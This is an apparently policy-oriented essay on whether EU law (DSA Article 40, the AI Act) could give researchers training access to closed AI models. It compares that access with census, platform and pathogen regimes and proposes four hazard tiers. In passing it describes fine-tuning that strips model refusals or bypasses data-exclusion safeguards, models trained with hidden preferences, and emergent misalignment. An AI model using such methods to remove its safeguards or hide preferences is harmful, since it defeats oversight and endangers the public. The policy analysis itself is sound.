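Some legal scholars favour a broad reading of Article 40 in general. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) argues that researchers know too little about platforms to specify in advance exactly which data they need. It therefore calls for access to "system-level data", which describes how a whole platform works over a period of time.

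But system-level data describes a service that people use. Nobody in Europe has used the tea model, because it would not exist until someone trained it. The delegated act allows for cases where a company cannot provide data because the data does not exist, which supports Meta's argument.

The line between finding data and creating it is not always clear. If researchers asked how often ChatGPT cited each newspaper last month, OpenAI might have to write a program to produce a new table. That table would still describe what had already happened, whereas training a model on the tea conversations would create a new system to study.

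Other parts of the law also favour the narrow reading. Article 40 (reproduced by Prighter) requires companies to explain the design and testing of their algorithms to regulators, but not to researchers. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model itself, and EU lawmakers could have used similar wording in Article 40 if they had wanted researchers to have that access. OpenAI also sold fine-tuning mainly to developers, as a separate product from ChatGPT, so it could argue that the designation doesn't cover fine-tuning.

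OpenAI could object to a request for the weights on security grounds even if the regulator accepted that they were data. The objection would be strong if the weights had to leave OpenAI's servers and weaker if they stayed. OpenAI might instead offer to run the tea team's test on existing models and return the scores, but the scores would not show whether the test works.

The tea team would also have to show that its research concerns a systemic risk in the EU. It could argue that ChatGPT might learn to steer people towards advertisers' products, and that researchers need a reliable test to detect this. ChatGPT began showing adverts in Europe in August 2026, and the DSA's risk assessments must cover consumer protection.

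The text of Article 40 supports a right to obtain records much better than a right to train models. The argument for access to model weights is reasonable, but acting on it would require a regulator willing to make an unusual demand and defend it in court, so it is a poor basis for planning a research project.

The narrower right could still be useful to them. If OpenAI has trained its own models with hidden preferences to check its safety tests, the tea team could request the results. These would show which tests missed the preferences, but the team couldn't try its own test on those models.

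### Is the chat function a "related system"?

Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of questions. Suppose a teenager talks to ChatGPT about depression every night, and ChatGPT never runs a search. A researcher studying whether such conversations do harm needs data about the chat function, which the designation may not fully cover.

Article 34(1) offers a way to include the chat function, because it requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a related system. In its announcement, the Commission also mentions its power to investigate related systems, but does not name any. In an excerpt published by MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked whether search and chat count as one service and, if not, whether this leaves gaps in the rules.

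OpenAI has a counterargument based on earlier designations. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. OpenAI could argue that a ChatGPT conversation is more like a private message than a web search.

But ChatGPT's functions are harder to separate than WhatsApp's. People ask for recipes and news in the same window, and ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. A change that makes the model more flattering could affect answers with and without search. It would make little sense for OpenAI to assess that risk only for answers that use search, so the case for treating chat as a related system seems stronger.

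If regulators agree, researchers could request records of ordinary conversations and of safety tests on the model that produced them. This would let them study more subjects without changing the meaning of "data", but the tea team would still have no clear right to a training run.

### What the AI Act gives regulators

The AI Act could give some academics closer access to a closed model than Article 40 does, because it lets the Commission evaluate models and appoint academics as independent experts. They could then examine the model, and perhaps fine-tune it if the evaluation required this.

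The Commission would choose the question, however. It might appoint the tea team to find out whether a particular model hides its preferences from users. The team could not use the appointment for its own project, and it could not apply for this access when the Commission had no investigation in mind.

### Which developers and models fall outside

The DSA's threshold is 45 million users, regardless of how capable a service's AI is. The Commission's November list includes the clothing retailer Zalando but not Anthropic's Claude, one of the most capable models in the world.

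| AI product | Position under the DSA's strictest rules, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated as a search engine |
| Google's AI Overviews | Part of Google Search, a designated service |
| Grok, as used within X | Part of X, a designated service; the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 |
| Google's separate Gemini app | Not on the list |
| Claude | Not on the list |
| Models that OpenAI sells to developers | Not on the list as a separate service |

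The rules could therefore cover a large AI model if a company built it into a designated service, and Agence Europe reports that the Commission holds this view. Researchers might then be able to request data about Gemini's role in Google Search but have no right to data about the same model in the Gemini app.

How companies count users also matters. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that everyone who uses ChatGPT should count towards the threshold, since any question could trigger a search. OpenAI counts only search users, but this made no difference because its figure was already far above 45 million. A company with a smaller chatbot could stay below the threshold for longer by counting the same way.

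A service can also lose its designation. The Commission ended Stripchat's in May 2025 because the adult video site had fewer than 45 million users, and the extra duties stopped four months later. A long study of a chatbot near that threshold could lose its legal basis in the same way.

Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as misleading answers before an election. It works less well for dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone build a weapon might be dangerous with only a thousand users, and a model that a developer uses only internally has no public users to count.

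The AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, however many users the model has. A law on training access could start from that category, which would cover Claude as well as ChatGPT's models, and could let regulators add smaller models with dangerous abilities.

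## Where does the comparison between data and models fail?

The comparison fails most seriously in what the rules must prevent. Census and platform rules protect the people described in the records, while rules on training access must also keep dangerous abilities from anyone who might misuse them. The risk of misuse matters a great deal for some projects and very little for the tea experiment, so a single set of rules would work poorly.

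### Training can create a new danger

Suppose a census researcher breaks the rules and publishes the payroll of a county's only steel mill. This harms the owner, and the Census Bureau knows whose confidential information was released. But the researcher can't make the records more sensitive than they already were.

Training can make a model more dangerous. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe how several of them fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus could escape people's immunity. They were testing whether excluding the data worked as a safeguard, but someone else could use the same method to get around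 it.

Researchers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned in a 2024 policy brief that customers can do this through ordinary customisation, and that no known method is guaranteed to prevent it. It concluded that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open model than people assume.

The strongest argument against copying the data regimes is that a researcher could pass every background check, follow the approved plan and publish a harmless paper, yet still leave behind a model that helps people make weapons. The victims might have no connection to the model or its training data. Neither a minimum cell size nor an oath of confidentiality would have revealed the problem.

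### Who could be harmed

A retrained model can harm the public only if someone with bad intentions gets access to it or to its dangerous answers. For this reason, Carter and Butchello (2026) distinguish hosted tools from released ones in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Once a developer has published a whole model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Carter and Butchello would accept lighter checks on users if the developer hosts the model and monitors its use.

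Training access can work the same way. The developer could limit the tea model to three named accounts and delete it when the project ends. This protects the public as long as the account holders are honest and nobody steals their passwords, so it is less reassuring for a model that could help with a weapon.

The people a project puts at risk also need someone to represent them. Steel mill owners don't vote on census projects, but the law requires the Census Bureau to protect their confidential data. An AI developer has no similar duty to everyone a retrained model might harm. It would also get most of the blame if an outside project went wrong and little of the benefit if it went well. It may therefore be too cautious with outside researchers while taking larger risks with its own products. For these reasons, a public authority should judge the most hazardous projects.

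### A table can't act, but a model can

Unlike a table of steel wages, a retrained model can answer new questions and, with the right tools, write programs or send emails.

Secure data facilities have some experience with this problem, because researchers use confidential records to train models and then want to take the models out of the facility. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found the existing checks on results unsuitable for trained models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that attacks a trained model to test whether the model reveals the records it was trained on.

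An AI developer could copy the procedure but would need different tests, because the software looks for leaked records and the developer has to find out what the model can now do. The developer could also switch off tools that a project doesn't need. For example, the tea team wants to know what the model recommends, so the model doesn't need to be able to send emails.

### Misuse has no agreed unit

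Officials can check a census table with a p-percent rule, and Facebook could express its privacy protection as an epsilon. Nobody has an equivalent measure of a model's misuse risk. A model that correctly answers 20 of 100 questions about nerve agents isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that answers 10, because the lower-scoring model may know the one step that an attacker can't find elsewhere.

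The privacy formulas also leave a lot to judgement, because someone has to choose the value of p or epsilon. Regulators of dangerous pathogens set controls without measuring risk in a single unit. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) lists the 20 criteria that US officials used in 2012 to decide which pathogens needed the strictest controls, including how easily someone could produce the pathogen, how long it survives in the environment and whether treatments exist. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* applies a more formal method that combines ratings on several criteria.

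A developer could also ask a model the same 200 dangerous questions before and after retraining. If the original answers 4 and the retrained model answers 5, training has probably changed little. If the retrained model answers 60, the developer should pause the project until a specialist has read the answers. This comparison doesn't require a unit for measuring danger, but it can only catch hazards that someone thought to test for.

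### Some safety research has to produce the harm

Some research on models requires producing the outcome that safeguards are meant to prevent. To study how easily training removes a model's refusals, a researcher has to remove some of them. An economist at a census center can work for a whole career without needing to disclose any firm's confidential data.

Privacy research sometimes works like this too, as when the Census Bureau attacked its own published tables. If nobody outside an AI company could run such attacks, the public would have to take the company's word that its safeguards work.

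Researchers can often use a harmless substitute. For example, they could train a model to refuse questions about cheese, then count how many examples it takes to undo the refusal. But developers train models much more thoroughly to refuse questions about weapons, so the result might not apply to those refusals. Some projects will need the real behaviour, and the safeguards on the public version of a model can hinder them. One researcher, commenting on the mid-2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties*, called safeguards against cyberattacks "a huge issue" for work on AI control, which aims to keep models from causing harm even if they try to.

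### Computing power and staff time

Training costs a developer more than sharing records does, because it uses chips that the developer could rent to customers or use for its next model. The size of this cost depends on the project. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so the tea team would need about 10¹⁹ calculations to train a model with a trillion weights on 1.8 million tokens. That is a millionth of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest category. A custom run on 100 billion tokens of ordinary documents would need more than 50,000 times as much computing, and a developer could reasonably refuse to pay for it.

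Small runs can cost even less if the developer trains only a small add-on, as Google does, because many teams can then share one copy of the model. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that the company Thinking Machines already saves a lot of computing by processing different users' jobs together.

Staff time may be harder to find. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the employees who know how to set up secure access may be too busy to do it. They suggest standard procedures, so that each project doesn't need its own negotiation, and one employee to handle communication with the outside team. At Census centers, the local administrator already fills this role.

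### The weights are worth stealing

Nobody can get back a stolen census file or a stolen model, but a rival company or a hostile government could start using the model immediately, and anyone who had it could remove its safeguards.

This is a good reason not to send a frontier model's weights to a university, as a regulator could do with platform data under Article 40(4). It is a weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning through an interface, because the researcher never handles the weights. Secrets can still leak in smaller ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that an evaluator who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another.

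Developers can limit these leaks by giving each team only the access its project requires, which Bucknall and Trager call "minimally sufficient access". The tea team might need the probabilities of a few drinks, but not of every possible token. One commenter on the forum post expects developers to build training interfaces that are safe even if an employee turns against the company. Outside researchers could then use much the same system, making their access cheaper to provide.

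### Models age faster than records

A 1987 census of factories is still useful to someone studying how industries change, but AI models have much shorter lives. OpenAI is retiring the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 29 months after the date in its version name, GPT-4.1 after 21 months and GPT-5 after 16. A six-month review therefore takes up far more of a model's life than of a dataset's.

Access also becomes easier to justify as a model ages. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, restricting research on the older closed one does little for public safety, although it may still protect trade secrets. Developers should therefore reconsider a refusal after six months or so.

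### Companies have more to lose from the findings

Statistical agencies have little reason to fear what researchers find, but a study of a closed model may show that its developer's safety claims are wrong. Developers benefit from learning about flaws before their customers do, but they might prefer to learn about them privately.

This can affect what outsiders feel able to say. In the same forum discussion, people argued over whether METR should reveal if it had special access to a model. One commenter saw a good reason not to, because other groups might pester developers for the same access if they knew, while evaluators were "relying solely on their goodwill". Others strongly disagreed. An economist with an approved census project doesn't have this reason to keep the access secret.

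Developers resemble Facebook and X more than the Census Bureau in this respect. Training access therefore needs the protections that platform research turned out to need, such as independent selection of researchers, and can't rely on the trust people place in a statistical agency.

### Much alignment research carries little hazard

Many studies in alignment, the research on how to make AI models behave as intended, involve training that would worry few people. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) is about training models to show concern for animals. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict how a personality trained into a model will carry over to new situations. A developer could allow such work, like the tea experiment, with few checks.

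Other studies fall in between. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigates why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in general. Two open-weight models, each with about 32 billion weights, were trained on material such as insecure computer code, then asked more than 1,400 everyday questions and another 320 designed to test for harm. The training examples wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but the trained model could give bad advice on almost anything.

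Researchers mostly do this kind of work on models they can download. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, examined a sample of papers and found that researchers who used closed models did almost nothing with them except prompt them.

Strict rules for all training would therefore block a lot of harmless research because of a smaller number of dangerous projects. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns against locking down low-risk systems because of worries about frontier ones, and it sets access mainly by a system's capability. For training access, the project also matters, since one team could use a frontier model to study tea while another used it to study how refusals fail.

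Training a model for a harmless purpose can still produce a harmful result. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a narrowly trained model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, and its answer scored 95 for misalignment. After further training on benign examples, its answer to the same prompt still scored 55. Developers should therefore test every retrained model and, when the project ends, delete any bad ones instead of trying to repair them.

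### Four levels of hazard

Bloomfield and colleagues have already matched data-access controls to levels of hazard, though for data about pathogens. Their lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure environment and could not take away the weights of models trained there on high-hazard data.

A similar scheme for training access could have four levels.

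| Hazard | Example | Who approves it | Tools from the data regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A preference for tea, or concern for animals | Nobody, if the researcher is accredited | A log of each run and spot checks |
| Moderate | Training on insecure code to see whether a model misbehaves more widely | The developer, within four weeks, with an appeal to an independent panel | An online workspace and a sample of transcripts |
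| High | Removing a frontier model's refusals | The independent panel, with a specialist | A locked room, full output review and a named security official at the university |
| Extreme | Training on data about how to make a virus spread more easily | A public authority, which would usually refuse | A government-approved facility, if the work goes ahead at all |

At every level, the developer would run the same automatic hazard tests after training. If the tea model unexpectedly started answering questions about explosives, the project would move up to the high level, and the team would lose access until the panel had reviewed it. A project could also move down. For example, someone who wants to study refusals could do most of the work on an older model and apply for the newest one only to confirm the result.

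Vetting can also become stricter at the higher levels. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that institutions vouch for scientists who want to use biological AI tools, and argues that this needs no new law.

Applicants should be able to tell which level their project falls in before they apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US rules that require scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people can disagree about this. They want objective categories, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. Developers could publish a list of typical projects at each level and add to it after every decision.

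### What the rules for dangerous pathogens add

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the US may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) traces the program to a 1996 law, which Congress passed after a member of the group Aryan Nations illegally obtained plague bacteria. Congress strengthened the rules after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes no broader federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties.

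A university that wants to study anthrax must register with the government. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit before the work starts. The university must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors can visit unannounced.

The most dangerous pathogens, including most forms of anthrax, are classed as Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them need at least three security barriers. Police or guards must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they got there. Staff must also report changes in themselves or their colleagues that might make someone unsuitable for the work. Officials added these checks in 2012, after the FBI had concluded that an army scientist with 30 years' experience sent the anthrax letters. A single background check at the start of his career might not have identified him as a risk.

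In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active clearances and denied access to 18 people. Nobody reported a theft. Laboratories reported 273 releases, such as possible exposures of staff, but none made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

Unlike the privacy regimes, these rules apply to anyone who holds the dangerous material, so a drug company has to register to keep anthrax in its own laboratory. Similar rules for AI would cover a developer's employees as well as outside academics, because a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests is dangerous whoever trained it.

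The rules also control what researchers may create. Scientists need special approval for some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to drugs. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the programme as a model for AI regulation, reports that the programme had prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments by late 2021. Census officials check what a project might reveal, but they have no reason to ask whether it will produce something more dangerous than the original records.

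#### What the pathogen rules cost researchers

Berger and colleagues interviewed people at affected institutions. Clearance took one to a few months for US citizens and could take much longer for foreigners, so some laboratories stopped hiring them. Background and suitability checks for Tier 1 could cost more than $2,000 per person. Several institutions cut back or ended their programmes for visiting scientists, and others gave up the research. The interviews don't establish how common these effects were.

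*Pathogen Security* reports figures from a study that counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2002. The last column shows how much the cost per paper rose.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
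| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules don't cover | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

If the cost per paper for anthrax and Ebola would otherwise have risen as much as it did for *Klebsiella*, then other factors made anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 1.5 times as expensive. The rules probably caused some of this increase, but the type of research may also have changed. The number of papers on each regulated organism still rose, because the government spent much more on the research. A field can survive strict rules if someone pays for the extra work, but AI safety researchers can't count on a similar increase in funding.

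#### Lists that are hard to leave

Wells and colleagues found no published criteria for removing a pathogen from Tier 1 or from the whole list. Officials had changed Tier 1 only twice since 2012, both times to add to it. Yet treatments exist for 73 percent of Tier 1 agents, compared with about 13 percent of the others. Governments may have paid for those treatments because they feared these agents most, so the figures don't show that Tier 1 is wrong. But officials should have a way to decide when a new treatment has made an agent less dangerous.

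Lists also miss hazards that nobody has named. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the programme's main weakness, because someone could engineer a pathogen that isn't on the list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* adds that the programme covers whole genomes but not shorter stretches of dangerous genetic code. Canada also keeps a list, but it requires laboratories to assess the risks of work on new, engineered pathogens before they can get a licence.

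AI developers should combine the two approaches in the same way. A published list would give most applicants a quick answer, and a specialist would assess unusual applications. Each entry should expire after a year unless the panel renews it, because a topic that looks dangerous today may be common knowledge by then.

Inspection should be easier for AI than for pathogens. The US government has to visit laboratories all over the country because each one keeps its own samples. If the weights never leave the developers, inspectors would need to check only a few companies' systems, plus the universities that handle high-hazard projects.

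### Which features transfer

| Feature of the data regimes | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection of researchers | Yes | Developers, like platforms, may favour friendly researchers |
| Deadlines and appeals | Yes | Delays do more harm because models retire quickly |
| Work on the provider's machines | Yes | It protects weights as well as it protects records |
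| Suspensions, bans and leniency for people who report mistakes | Yes | A contract can set them |
| Accreditation of researchers | With changes | Add knowledge of the hazard for high-risk projects |
| Proof that the project needs this data | With changes | Ask why a model with public weights won't do |
| Review of results | With changes | Test what the retrained model can do, as well as what the paper reveals |
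| Freedom to publish | With changes | Allow the removal of dangerous instructions, but not of embarrassing findings |
| Free or cheap access | With changes | Give each team a fixed allowance of training runs |
| Minimum cell sizes and p-percent rules | No | They measure what a number reveals about a person or firm |
| Noise that protects privacy | No, unless the training examples contain personal data | It doesn't make a dangerous ability safe |
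| Sending the material to the researcher's university | No, for the newest models | Nobody can recall stolen weights |
| Trust in the provider's neutrality | No | The findings may embarrass the developer |
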